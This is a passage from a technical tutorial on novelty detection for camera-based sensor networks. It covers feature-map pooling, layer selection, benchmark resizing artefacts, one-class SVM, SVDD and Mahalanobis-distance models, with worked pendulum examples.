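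To construct such images, Jacobsen and colleagues built a classifier whose layers can run backwards. It converts an image into an equally long list of numbers, but only the first few, one per class, determine the prediction. They combined the class numbers from one image with the rest of the numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the first image's class scores. This worked on handwritten digits and on ImageNet, where the classifier's error rate of 29.5% was close to that of a standard network, ResNet-18 (30.4%). They also used gradient descent to adjust images until their scores on a conventional network, ResNet-152, approximately matched those of other images.

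Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the usual training objective for classifiers, which encourages the network to use features that predict the label, but not to use every relevant feature. The squared error used for the pendulum likewise does not encourage the network to represent the wall.

These images are artificial, so they do not show how often a real fault would go undetected. The experiments also matched the network's final scores, so they apply most to a detector that reads only those scores. In the reversible network, the numbers that the classifier does not use did change, and a detector that read them could have detected the change. Features from layers before the output may also retain evidence that the prediction does not use.

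Training a network to withstand small adversarial changes can make this problem worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained this way were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended ones. Developers who train a sensor network this way should therefore check that it still responds to changes that ought to alter its output.

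### The detector may read less than the head

The guarantee requires the detector to receive everything that h receives, but in practice the detector usually receives only a summary. In the cart-pole network of Pulsipher and colleagues, the last block outputs 256 maps of 4 by 4 values. The prediction head receives all 4,096 values, but they give the detector only one number per map because they consider thousands of features too many for fitting an effective one-class model.

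Let r be the step that reduces the maps, so that the score is D(r(φ(x))). Two images can then have the same r(φ(x)) but different φ(x), and so different predictions. For example, if r keeps the largest value in each map, it gives the same result for a map with a 5 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere as for one with the 5 in its bottom right corner. The head can have a different weight for each corner, so its output may change while the novelty score stays the same.

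In one pendulum test, the prediction changed but the detector missed it. For the network trained only on clean frames, blurring raised the mean error from 0.024 to 0.165. The output is a point on the unit circle, so an error of 0.165 can mean an angle off by up to 9.5 degrees, compared with 1.4 degrees for 0.024. The blur must have altered the last block's maps, since the head has no other input. Yet the detector that Pulsipher and colleagues chose for that block flagged none of the blurred frames. They tried 18 ways of reading and scaling the block's values, and none caught more than about 5% of these frames.

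All 18 reduced each map to one number and then fitted the same type of one-class model. The reduction could have discarded the information, or the one-class model's boundary could have been too loose. The results do not distinguish between these explanations. In either case, the head's input contained evidence of the blur that the detector missed.

### Early layers react to differences that later layers remove

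The guarantee also holds for a detector that reads an early layer, provided it reads all of that layer's values, because all later layers are computed from them. But an early feature can change without affecting the prediction. ReLU converts both −4 and −1 to 0, and max-pooling returns 3 for both a window containing 3, 1, 0, 2 and one containing 3, 2, 2, 2. Later filters can also cancel differences that survive these steps. If g is the blocks between an early layer φ₁ and the head, then g(φ₁(x′)) can equal g(φ₁(x)) even when φ₁(x′) and φ₁(x) differ.

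Pulsipher and colleagues trained another pendulum network on both clean and splattered frames, so splattered frames were normal for it and blurred frames were novel. Its mean error was 0.055 on splattered frames and 0.069 on blurred frames. The detector on its first block flagged every blurred frame, while the one on its last block flagged about 10%.

If an operator accepts the error on splattered frames, many of the first-block alarms were probably unnecessary. The averages don't show how many, because some blurred frames may have had much larger errors than others. The network's error on clean frames was only 0.019, so an operator who needs that accuracy would want the alarms. The two detectors also reduced their maps differently, so the difference in layer may not be the only cause of the gap.

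### Should novelty or error be the target?

On a test that labels all blurred frames as novel, the first-block detector catches 100% of them and the last-block detector catches 10%. The last-block detector might well do better if the detectors only had to flag readings with an error above, say, 0.1, because it would raise fewer alarms over acceptable readings. The argument for reusing features assumes that a detector should ignore harmless changes, but a pure novelty test treats ignoring them as a failure.

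Guérin and colleagues found that the choice of target also changes how published monitors compare. They tested six monitors on the same 54 combinations of test set and network that they used for their simulated perfect detector, and compared each pair statistically. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training features and rejects anything outside them, clearly caught the largest share of prediction errors but did not have the same lead in catching novel inputs. ReAct clips unusually high activations before computing a score, and its benefit was clearest when errors were the target. For every monitor except Outside-the-Box, they used the threshold that gave the best balance of errors caught and good predictions kept, which a developer could not find without labelled failures.

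The change in rankings supports their case for judging monitors by error, but detecting errors and detecting novelty have long been closely connected. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) treats them as related problems and scores both by the classifier's highest class probability. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) describes the purpose of novelty detection as filtering out samples on which the model "cannot make proper predictions".

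Novelty labels are still worth keeping because a network can be right by luck. With the lens covered, a classifier that guesses between two equally common classes is right half the time. A test based only on error would count half of the alarms on those frames as false, even though the operator should get an alarm for all of them. The problem is smaller for measurements. If the pendulum network guessed angles uniformly at random, only about 3% of its guesses would be within 5 degrees of the truth.

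Ferreira and colleagues note that comparing the average error on accepted images with that on rejected ones avoids having to choose an error tolerance for measurements. The pendulum network, trained only on clean frames, has a mean error of 0.44 on an equal mix of clean, blurred and foggy frames. The last-block detector rejects every foggy frame, about 3% of the clean ones and none of the blurred ones. If the rejected clean frames are typical, the mean error is about 0.10 on accepted frames and 1.11 on rejected ones, so the detector removes most of the error despite missing half the novel frames.

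Even a large prediction error may do no harm. Ferreira and colleagues contrast a car that misses a pedestrian with one that mistakes a tree for a street lamp, which might not change the car's behaviour. Similarly, a 5-degree error can make the controller push the cart the wrong way when the pole is nearly upright, but may not change the direction of the push when the pole leans by 30 degrees. Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend testing the monitor inside the complete system. One approach they describe is to run the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor, then count the accidents it prevents and the time the system loses to alarms.

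A developer who wants a monitor to predict a network's errors could also train it directly on those errors. Rahman and colleagues describe auxiliary networks trained on examples of a base network's successes and failures. One such monitor uses an object detector's internal features to predict whether the detector's accuracy on an image will fall below a set level. However, labelled failures are rarely available for a new camera in a plant.

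A developer who fits the detector to normal images can still judge it by the errors it catches, but the test set should include novel inputs. Guérin and colleagues observe that tests of error detection rarely include any. Ferreira and colleagues add that the test should cover every threat found in the safety analysis, because a monitor's ability to catch errors can vary by threat. For the pendulum, that would mean separately reporting the errors caught under fog, blur, blockages and a slipped camera.

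## Choosing the layer and reducing its feature maps to a vector

To use the sensor network's own features, a developer has to choose a layer to monitor and turn its feature maps into a vector that a one-class model can handle. In the cart-pole network, the 256 maps of the last block hold 4,096 values per image. A one-class model that uses the Mahalanobis distance requires the covariance matrix of its inputs, which has n(n + 1)/2 free entries for n inputs. That is about 8.4 million entries for all 4,096 values, compared with 32,896 for 256 inputs, one per map. The distance also uses the inverse of this matrix, which exists only if there are more training images than inputs. Keeping all 4,096 values would therefore require at least 4,097 training images, and many more for a reliable estimate.

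Models without a covariance matrix also have trouble with long vectors. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) fits one-class support vector machines (SVMs), which draw a boundary around the normal examples. It shortens the vectors first because these models perform better with fewer inputs. Early layers need this more than late ones because their maps are larger. Pooling reduces a layer with 64 maps of 32 by 32 values from 65,536 values to 64.

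### Reducing each map to one number

The simplest ways to reduce a map P to one number are to take its mean or its maximum. Pulsipher and colleagues also use two-directional principal component analysis (PCA), a technique from face recognition that multiplies the map by a matrix on each side, giving QᵀPW. To get a single number, one keeps only the first column of each matrix, q and w:

qᵀPw = Σₐ Σ_b qₐ w_b P(a, b).

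This is a weighted sum of the map's cells, in which the cell at row a and column b has the weight qₐw_b. The training images determine the weights. If P̄ is the average map over K training images, then w is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue of

(1/K) Σₖ (Pₖ − P̄)ᵀ(Pₖ − P̄),

and q comes from the same formula with the two factors in the opposite order. For 4-by-4 maps these matrices have only ten free entries each, so they are easy to estimate. If all the weights are equal, the result is the mean multiplied by a constant.

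The table compares these summaries on invented maps. The weighted sum uses q = (0.7, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) for the rows and w = (0.1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1) for the columns.

| 4-by-4 map | Maximum | Mean | Standard deviation | qᵀPw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every cell is 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.56 |
| One cell rises to 9 (row 1, column 2) | 9 | 1.5 | 1.94 | 6.48 |
| The 9 is in row 4, column 1 instead | 9 | 1.5 | 1.94 | 2.64 |
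| Both of those cells are 9 | 9 | 2 | 2.65 | 6.56 |
| Every cell is 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 3.84 |

When one cell in a 16-cell map rises from 1 to 9, the maximum does too, but the mean only rises from 1 to 1.5. A rise of 0.5 in every cell would have the same effect on the mean. In a 32-by-32 map, the same change in one cell would raise the mean by less than 0.01. The maximum doesn't change if a second cell also rises to 9. Neither summary changes when an activation only moves to a different place in the map.

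The weighted sum does change with the move, from 6.48 to 2.64. But 2.64 is almost the same as the 2.56 for a map with no spot, so a detector using this sum would probably miss a spot in the bottom left corner. The weights are largest in the rows and columns where the normal maps vary most. A part of the frame where normal images never change can therefore get almost no weight, even though a change there would be suspicious.

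Positive and negative values can also cancel in the average if the maps come straight from the convolution, before ReLU removes the negative ones. The edge filter described at the start gives 3 at a rod's left edge and −3 at its right edge, so its map averages zero whether or not there is a rod in the frame. Abdelzad and colleagues avoid this by averaging the absolute values.

Some recent detectors keep several numbers per map. *DAVIS* (2026) criticises the mean for discarding peak intensity and variance, and replaces or supplements it with the maximum and standard deviation. In the table, the standard deviation distinguishes one bright spot from a slight rise everywhere, which the mean cannot do. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) uses the maximum, the minimum and the fraction of the map that is active. For a network trained on CIFAR-10,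 each of these summaries formed clusters by class when projected onto two dimensions. They evidently retain a lot of information about normal images, although this doesn't show that novel images fall outside the clusters. Using three numbers per map would also turn 256 inputs into 768 and give the covariance matrix 295,296 free entries.

No single way of summarizing a feature map has proved best in general. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, tried maximum and average pooling over windows of various sizes and over whole maps, and averaging over the whole map worked best. Pulsipher and colleagues preferred the maximum for the first block of the pendulum network and the weighted sum for the last. The two teams tested different kinds of novelty, so their results don't contradict each other.

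### Scaling the vector and shortening it further

The raw size of a change says little about how unusual it is. Suppose that, over the normal images, the maximum of a map has a standard deviation of 4 and its mean has a standard deviation of 0.1. The spot in the table then moves the maximum by two standard deviations and the mean by five, so the mean is the more sensitive summary even though it changes less. Standardisation puts every feature on this scale:

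v′ = (v − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation over the training images. The developer keeps them fixed for new images. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for scale by itself, but in a one-class SVM with the usual kernel a feature that ranges over hundreds would swamp one that ranges from 0 to 1.

An alternative is to map each feature's training range to the interval from 0 to 1, using (v − v_min)/(v_max − v_min). One extreme training image can compress the scaled values of all the others. For example, if a feature lies between 0 and 2 on all training images except one, where it reaches 100, the others fall between 0 and 0.02. Pulsipher and colleagues recommend standardisation for data with such outliers. Outliers affect it less, but they still inflate σ.

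If a filter never responds to normal images, its standard deviation σ on them is zero, and the formula divides by zero. Setting a small minimum for σ is safer than deleting the feature, because a response from that filter to a new image is good evidence of novelty.

*Prototype Fusion* (2026) instead divides each averaged vector by its length, so that only its direction matters. This makes sense if the overall strength of the features varies for harmless reasons. However, if haze halved every feature, the vector's direction would stay the same and the detector would miss the haze, so for a camera in a plant this choice needs testing on hazy frames.

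If the vector is still too long for the number of training images, ordinary PCA can shorten it by keeping only the first few principal components, typically enough to retain a set share of the total variance. The features should be standardised first, since those with the largest scales would otherwise dominate the components.

Developers who use PCA to save computation also risk discarding evidence that a detector needs, especially if they keep few components. In the earlier example of a camera with two pixels, a one-class model that received only the first component would miss the abnormal frame (5, −5). The discarded component, the difference between the pixels, would have revealed it.

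### Choosing one layer with a sample of novel images

The pendulum tests on blurred frames showed that a detector on an early block can catch a disturbance that one on the last block mostly misses. The best layer therefore depends on the kind of novelty, which the developer usually doesn't know in advance.

Many novelty detectors for classifiers use the layer just before the output. Abdelzad and colleagues argue that this layer is poorly suited to novelty detection because training has shaped it to separate the classes. In a ResNet (a type of convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10, a two-dimensional projection of this layer's features shows ten clusters, one for each class, and the detector must distinguish novel images from all ten. At a well-chosen earlier layer, the normal images form a single cluster.

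To find such a layer, Abdelzad and colleagues fit a one-class SVM to the pooled training features of every layer. They then test each one on normal images and a sample of novel images, with the threshold set to accept 95% of the normal ones. The detection error is the average of the two error rates:

½ · 5% + ½ · FPR95.

The developer monitors the layer with the lowest detection error. The novel sample therefore determines which SVM the developer uses, although it doesn't affect that SVM's boundary.

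That would introduce little bias if every novel sample led to the same layer. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet, Abdelzad and colleagues arrived at layer 13 with all four novel datasets they tried: TinyImageNet (photographs from 200 classes), LSUN and iSUN (photographs of scenes), and SVHN (house numbers). The best layer did depend on the sensor network and its training data. It was layer 9 for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. For VGG-16, an older design, it was the second convolutional layer with CIFAR-10 and the first pooling layer with CIFAR-100.

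At layer 13, the detector reached an AUROC of 98.3% on TinyImageNet, 99.1% on LSUN and 98.7% on the house numbers. The classifier's highest class probability, a standard baseline, reached 87.7%, 90.3% and 93.0%. These results are impressive for a simple one-class model, but the way the test images were prepared casts doubt on some of them.

### How resizing can make novel images easy to detect

CIFAR images are 32 by 32 pixels, so researchers have to crop or shrink larger photographs before using them as novelties. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced a detector called ODIN, made one LSUN test set by cropping 10,000 scenes and another by shrinking them. Other papers adopted these sets.

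Shrinking a photograph can create patterns that were not in the original. For example, a row of pixels with a thin bright stripe at every fourth position has the values 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. Averaging each group of four gives a faint grey, 0.25, 0.25. Keeping only every fourth pixel gives 1, 1 or 0, 0, depending on the starting position. In a real photograph this effect, called aliasing, turns fine texture into jagged edges and speckle. A detector can then score highly by recognising the speckle, even if it cannot tell a bedroom from a frog.

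*CSI* (2020) reported that the shrunken LSUN and ImageNet sets contained such artificial noise and that simple image statistics could detect these sets. It introduced corrected versions of both. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) shrank the LSUN photographs in several ways. It found that existing detectors had unusually low FPR95 when the photographs were shrunk with nearest-neighbour resizing, which keeps single pixels as in the example.

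Wang and colleagues also warn about linear interpolation, which blends only the pixels closest to each new position. They found that it creates severe artefacts that make novel images easy to detect, and they list the study by Abdelzad and colleagues among those that used it. In their own tests, Wang and colleagues used Lanczos interpolation, which draws on a wider area of pixels.

They also tested Abdelzad and colleagues' method on images prepared this way, using iSUN to choose the layer. With VGG-16 and CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 88.0% on LSUN and 87.1% on TinyImageNet, down from the original 98.2% and 95.9%. Resizing can't explain the whole drop, because the score also fell on house numbers, from 97.3% to 91.7%, and *CSI* reported no problem with those images. The two teams also trained separate networks and used different novel images to select the layer.

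The artefacts may also have affected which layer looked best. Speckle is a pattern of neighbouring pixels, which the first few layers are sensitive to. In Wang and colleagues' tests with VGG-16, the fifth layer was best for the house numbers, but the last was best for LSUN. If the early-layer advantage on LSUN came from speckle, that would help explain why all four of Abdelzad and colleagues' novel sets led to the same layer. This is a conjecture, but it is a good reason not to copy their choice of layer without a new test. A plant camera could have a similar problem if the software resizes live frames differently from the training frames, because the detector may react to the resizing rather than to anything in the scene.

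### A detector at every layer

Since house numbers and scenes call for different layers, Wang and colleagues fit a detector at each one. Their method, LA-OOD, works as follows:

1. It averages each feature map and standardises the resulting vector.
2. It fits a one-class SVM to each layer's vectors. To tune the SVMs without real novel images, it generates artificial outliers from the normal training data.
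3. It alternates between adjusting the sensor network and refitting the SVMs. The network's new training objective is its original loss plus a weighted sum of the SVMs' losses.
4. For a new image, it computes a score at every layer and uses the highest one as the novelty score.

The highest score is meaningful only if the layers' scores have similar scales, which is the purpose of the standardisation in the first step.

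The third step changes the sensor network, so a developer who has already validated the network for use in a plant would have to validate it again. The benefit is also unclear. For fixed SVMs, the added term shrinks when the training examples that define a boundary move further apart, which doesn't obviously make the normal class more compact, and Wang and colleagues don't report results without this step. A developer could leave out this step and still use the rest of the method.

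Wang and colleagues tested LA-OOD on three network designs, each trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The novel images came from LSUN and TinyImageNet, or showed house numbers, textures or a single random colour. The table compares LA-OOD's AUROC with that of the best of four competing methods, which can differ from cell to cell.

| Network and training data | Five-set average: LA-OOD | Five-set average: best competitor | LSUN: LA-OOD | LSUN: best competitor |
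|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 91.7% | 87.3% | 88.0% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 91.2% | 89.1% | 92.0% |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 91.5% | 84.4% | 94.0% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 86.0% | 75.3% | 72.5% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 83.4% | 76.8% | 65.3% | 77.5% |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-100 | 86.3% | 79.8% | 69.7% | 77.4% |

LA-OOD has the best average in every row, mainly because of its results on simple images. With VGG-16 and CIFAR-100, it reached 96.7% on single-colour images, while ODIN was close to chance at 51.2%. A camera fault could plausibly produce a blank frame, so poor detection of such images is a serious weakness in a detector that uses only the network's output.

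On LSUN, however, LA-OOD did worse than the best competitor in all six settings, and in five of them it also did worse than simply using the highest class probability. The last layers are the most useful for these scenes. Taking the highest score over all layers probably hurts because a normal image gets a high score if even one early layer gives it one. A developer who uses this method loses some accuracy on complex scenes but covers simple faults much better.

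The results for individual layers show that picking one by intuition is risky. On a mixture of all five novel sets, the AUROC of the detectors on VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 rose from 60.2% at the first layer to 89.6% at the third, fell to 66.0% at the ninth, and rose to 91.6% at the thirteenth and last. With CIFAR-100, the third layer was the best at 83.7%, and the last reached only 73.5%. The twelfth scored 37.8%, meaning it usually rated normal images as more novel than novel ones. LA-OOD was only about two points better than the best single layer in each case (93.7% and 85.3%), but it didn't need novel images to find that layer.

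### What a perfect choice of layer could achieve

Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how much a developer could gain by always knowing the best hidden layer. They scored each layer l by its "energy",

E(x) = −T log Σᵢ exp(aᵢ/T),

where the aᵢ are the layer's activations and T is a constant. They then used the true labels to select the layer with the highest AUROC. For some layers novel images had lower energy than normal ones, so they also used the labels to decide which direction counted as novel. Their results are therefore an estimate of what the layers contain, and no developer could expect to reach them in practice.

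For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, using the best hidden layer instead of the output layer's energy raised the average AUROC on distant novelties from 91.2% to 96.0%. The gains were larger on degraded images, from 71.3% to 96.7% for fog, from 84.7% to 97.3% for defocus blur, and from 56.5% to 83.0% for changes in brightness. For a plant camera, the case for hidden layers is therefore stronger than the usual benchmarks of new classes suggest.

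Even with this advantage, hidden layers don't always detect novelty better than the output layer. Guglielmo and Masana compared the two in 24 combinations of network design, training set and type of novelty, and the output layer was better in eight. Six of those eight involved novel classes similar to the training classes.

Guglielmo and Masana then tried to obtain the gain without labels, by combining the energies of all layers into one vector and applying a standard detector to it. On CIFAR-10, the best version, which measured distance to the nearest training vectors, reached 85.1% on similar novelties and 89.0% on distant ones. The output layer's energy alone did better, with 87.6% and 91.2%. They conclude that how to choose a layer remains an open problem. In another experiment, they trained the hidden layers to separate normal images from a set of outliers. This raised the AUROC on distant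 novelties to 98.5%, but lowered the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 82.3% to 78.2%.

### Choosing layers from normal images alone

Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, reached a more cautious conclusion about single layers in large pretrained models, including CLIP, which learned to match photographs with captions. A hidden layer on its own gave at best small and inconsistent improvements over the last layer. This may be partly because they passed the hidden features through the model's final projection or classification step, which had been trained to work with the last layer. LA-OOD fits a new one-class model to each layer, so it tests the early layers more fairly.

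Combining layers worked better. Meza De la Jara and colleagues average the confidence scores of several layers, always including the last, and select the combination using only unlabelled normal images. For each candidate combination, they sort the normal images' scores into the bins of a histogram and calculate the entropy

H = −Σ_b p_b log p_b,

where p_b is the share of images in bin b. They choose the combination with the lowest entropy. If all the scores fell into one bin, H would be 0, and if they were spread evenly over ten bins, it would be about 2.3.

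With ImageNet as the normal data, this lowered CLIP's average FPR95 on four novel sets from 45.6% to 29.0% in one version of the model and from 42.3% to 30.7% in another. In the second version, FPR95 fell from 57.3% to 25.5% on textures but rose from 37.4% to 45.6% on one set of scenes.

Low entropy only means that normal images have similar scores. A layer that gave every image the same score would have an entropy of zero and detect nothing, much like a collapsed Deep SVDD. Including the last layer in every combination reduces this risk, but a developer should still test the selected layers on simulated faults. Meza De la Jara and colleagues also found that the best combination changed with the normal data. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026), which also uses normal data to select layers, reports that the useful depth in medical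 images depends on the type of scan.

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, transform the hidden features before scoring them. For each selected layer, they train an autoencoder to reconstruct the layer's activations rather than the image. For ResNet-50, each code has 1,024 numbers, and the autoencoder sets all but the largest 64 or 96 to zero. They hope each remaining number corresponds to a recognisable pattern, such as a spider's web. At test time, the method uses the angle between the image's code and the average code of the predicted class to measure their similarity, then averages the similarity over the layers. If it is low, the image is probably novel.

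The benefit depends on the network. With a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the method's average AUROC over eight sets of novel classes was 92.4%, compared with 89.4% for the best of seven existing methods. With the convolutional ResNet-50, the average was 89.6% against 89.3%, and FPR95 was slightly worse (30.5% against 29.3%). On SSB-Hard, whose classes resemble those of ImageNet, the method reached only 64.3% with ResNet-50, while the classifier's highest raw class score reached 72.5%. For convolutional sensor networks, these results hardly justify training extra autoencoders, since avoiding such training is one of the main reasons to use the network's own features.

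The tests support using several layers. In the transformer, adding hidden layers improved the AUROC on every dataset. Textures and corrupted images were easiest to detect in earlier layers, while some sets of new classes were easiest in the last layer. Karmacharya and colleagues also found that a plain average of the layers was competitive with more elaborate weightings, which require some idea of where the novelty will show up.

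The pendulum network doesn't predict a class, so a frame's code can't be compared with the average code of its predicted class. The average over all normal frames may be a poor substitute, because a rod pointing left and a rod pointing right may produce very different features, and their average may resemble neither. The one-class model therefore has to describe normal frames whose features may lie along a curve or form several groups.

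## Fitting a one-class model: boundaries, densities and distances

Suppose the pooled feature vector of a pendulum frame has only two entries. After standardisation they are √2·cos θ and √2·sin θ, where θ is the rod's angle, so every normal frame lies on a circle of radius √2. A covered lens might produce the vector (0, 0), at the circle's centre, which no rod angle can produce. A one-class model should therefore flag the centre, even though it is the average of the normal frames. Some common models flag it and others don't, depending on what they assume about the shape of normal data.

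### Drawing a boundary with the one-class SVM

The one-class SVM assumes only that normal examples fill a region with a fairly simple boundary. In *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (1999; journal version, Schölkopf, 2001), Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues sought a region that a new normal example would fall outside with probability at most ν, a number between 0 and 1 that the user picks in advance.

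The method maps each feature vector v to a point Φ(v) in a space with many more dimensions. There it looks for a flat boundary, w·Φ(v) = ρ, with the training points on one side and the origin on the other. The distance from the origin to this boundary is ρ/‖w‖, and the method tries to make it large. For n training vectors the problem is

minimise over w, ξ, ρ: ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to w·Φ(vᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

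The slack ξᵢ is zero for a training vector on the correct side of the boundary and positive for one on the origin's side, which counts as a training outlier. A small ν penalizes outliers heavily.

To solve this, introduce a multiplier αᵢ ≥ 0 for each boundary constraint and βᵢ ≥ 0 for each constraint ξᵢ ≥ 0. The Lagrangian is

½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ ξᵢ − Σᵢ αᵢ(w·Φ(vᵢ) − ρ + ξᵢ) − Σᵢ βᵢξᵢ.

At the solution, its derivatives with respect to w, ρ and each ξᵢ are zero, which gives

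w = Σᵢ αᵢΦ(vᵢ), Σᵢ αᵢ = 1, αᵢ + βᵢ = 1/(νn).

Because βᵢ can't be negative, αᵢ can't exceed 1/(νn). Substituting these results into the Lagrangian leaves the dual problem:

minimise over α: ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(vᵢ, vⱼ)

subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1/(νn) and Σᵢ αᵢ = 1,

where the kernel k(u, v) stands for Φ(u)·Φ(v). Since only k appears, nobody has to compute Φ. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(u, v) = exp(−γ‖u − v‖²), which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The novelty score is

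s(v) = ρ − Σᵢ αᵢk(vᵢ, v),

and a positive score means novel. Training vectors with αᵢ = 0 have no effect on the score, and the rest are the support vectors. To find ρ, Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues take any training vector whose αᵢ lies strictly between 0 and its upper limit. Such a vector is exactly on the boundary, so ρ equals its kernel sum.

For example, if the training points are 0 and 1 on a line and γ = 1, their kernel value is e⁻¹ = 0.368, and by symmetry each has a weight of ½. The boundary value is therefore ρ = ½·1 + ½·0.368 = 0.684. At 0.5 the kernel sum is e^(−0.25) = 0.779, which is above ρ, so 0.5 is normal. At 2 the sum is ½·e⁻⁴ + ½·e⁻¹ = 0.193, so 2 is novel. The boundary passes through the training points themselves, so even 1.01 is novel, with a sum of 0.680.

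According to the documentation of ELKI, a data-mining library, the method only detects outliers close to the origin in the kernel's space, and its results are mixed without tuning. This seriously limits the linear kernel, where Φ(v) = v. If the normal features are all positive, a vector a hundred times as long as any training vector is even further from the origin and looks normal. The Gaussian kernel avoids this problem. Since k(v, v) = 1, every Φ(v) has length 1, and a vector far from the training data has a Φ(v) nearly at right angles to w and a kernel sum close to zero.

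### Choosing γ and ν

The parameter γ sets how far the influence of a training vector reaches. The table repeats the example with other values.

| γ | Boundary value ρ | Kernel sum at 0.5 | Kernel sum at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.975 | 0.788 |
| 1 | 0.684 | 0.779 | 0.193 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.082 | 0.000 |

With γ = 10, the region splits into separate pockets around the two training points, so the point midway between them becomes novel. On the pendulum's circle, the model can make the opposite mistake and accept a novel point. With γ = ½, the kernel sum is higher at the centre (0.368) than on the circle (0.309), so the model accepts the centre. With γ = 2, the sum is 0.018 at the centre and 0.143 on the circle, so the model flags the centre as novel.

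Pulsipher and colleagues set γ to one divided by the number of features, which gives the ½ that fails here. The rule is still reasonable because it keeps typical kernel values about the same as the number of features changes. If d standardised features are independent, the squared distance between two normal vectors averages 2d, so multiplying by γ = 1/d gives about 2 and a typical kernel value of e⁻² ≈ 0.14. With γ = 1 and 256 features, the typical value would be e⁻⁵¹², and the kernel would treat each training image as similar only to itself. Almost every training image would then be a support vector, and the detector would flag almost every new image, even normal ones. A developer can detect this problem by counting the support vectors and scoring normal images held out of the fit.

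Wang and colleagues instead searched ten values of γ between 0.001 and 1, testing them on their artificial outliers, and narrowed the range for each combination of network and training set. The search takes more computation than a fixed rule, but it would probably have ruled out γ = ½ for the pendulum's circle if any of the artificial outliers had landed near the centre.

The parameter ν controls how many training images the boundary may leave out. An outlier in the training set has ξᵢ > 0, which forces βᵢ = 0 and αᵢ = 1/(νn) at the solution. The weights αᵢ sum to 1, so at most νn training vectors can be outliers. No weight exceeds 1/(νn), so at least νn must be support vectors. Wang and colleagues used ν = 0.001 with the 50,000 CIFAR training images, which allows at most 50 outliers and requires at least 50 support vectors at each layer.

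Pulsipher and colleagues used ν = 0.0001 because they were confident that their training data contained no mislabeled images. Their pendulum network had about 5,400 training frames, so νn is about 0.5, less than one frame, and the boundary has to enclose all of them. The first-block detector raised false alarms on 1.4% of new clean frames, and the last-block detector on 2.7%. The bound on training outliers therefore does not limit the false-alarm rate in use, and developers usually set the alarm level separately.

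A very small ν is also risky when the training set contains bad images. Pulsipher and colleagues trained another pendulum network on frames with random blockages, some of which hid the rod completely. The first-block detector for that network flagged only 22% of blurred frames, compared with 100% for the network trained on clean frames. They suggest that the frames with a fully hidden rod caused the drop and recommend removing them. A larger ν might also have helped by letting the boundary exclude some of those frames.

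### Support vector data description

Support vector data description (SVDD), which Tax and Duin developed, encloses the training points in a sphere instead of separating them from the origin. With centre c and radius R, the problem is

minimise over R, c, ξ: R² + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to ‖Φ(vᵢ) − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

The same steps as before give c = Σᵢ αᵢΦ(vᵢ) and the dual problem

maximise over α: Σᵢ αᵢk(vᵢ, vᵢ) − Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼk(vᵢ, vⱼ),

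with the same constraints on α. For the Gaussian kernel k(vᵢ, vᵢ) = 1, so the first sum is always 1 and the rest is the one-class SVM's objective with its sign reversed. The two methods then find the same weights and the same boundary. In the example with training points 0 and 1, the squared radius is 0.316, and the squared distances from the centre are 0.126 for the point 0.5 and 1.298 for the point 2, so the verdicts don't change.

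SVDD and the one-class SVM are equivalent whenever k(v, v) is the same for every v. With a linear kernel, k(v, v) varies, and SVDD fits an ordinary sphere around the training vectors while the one-class SVM fits a plane. An ordinary sphere around the pendulum's circle would contain its centre, so linear SVDD would miss the covered lens. Deep SVDD replaces the fixed map Φ with a network trained for one-class classification.

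### The Gaussian model and the Mahalanobis distance

A simpler assumption is that the normal vectors form a single cloud with a normal distribution. Its density falls as the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean μ rises:

D²(v) = (v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training vectors. Suppose two features have zero means, unit variances and a correlation of 0.9. Then

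Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.19) × [[1, −0.9], [−0.9, 1]],

since the determinant is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. For the vector (1, 1), D² = (1 + 1 − 1.8)/0.19 = 1.05. For (1, −1), D² = (1 + 1 + 1.8)/0.19 = 20. Both vectors are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but two features that normally rise together have moved apart in (1, −1), which is much more suspicious.

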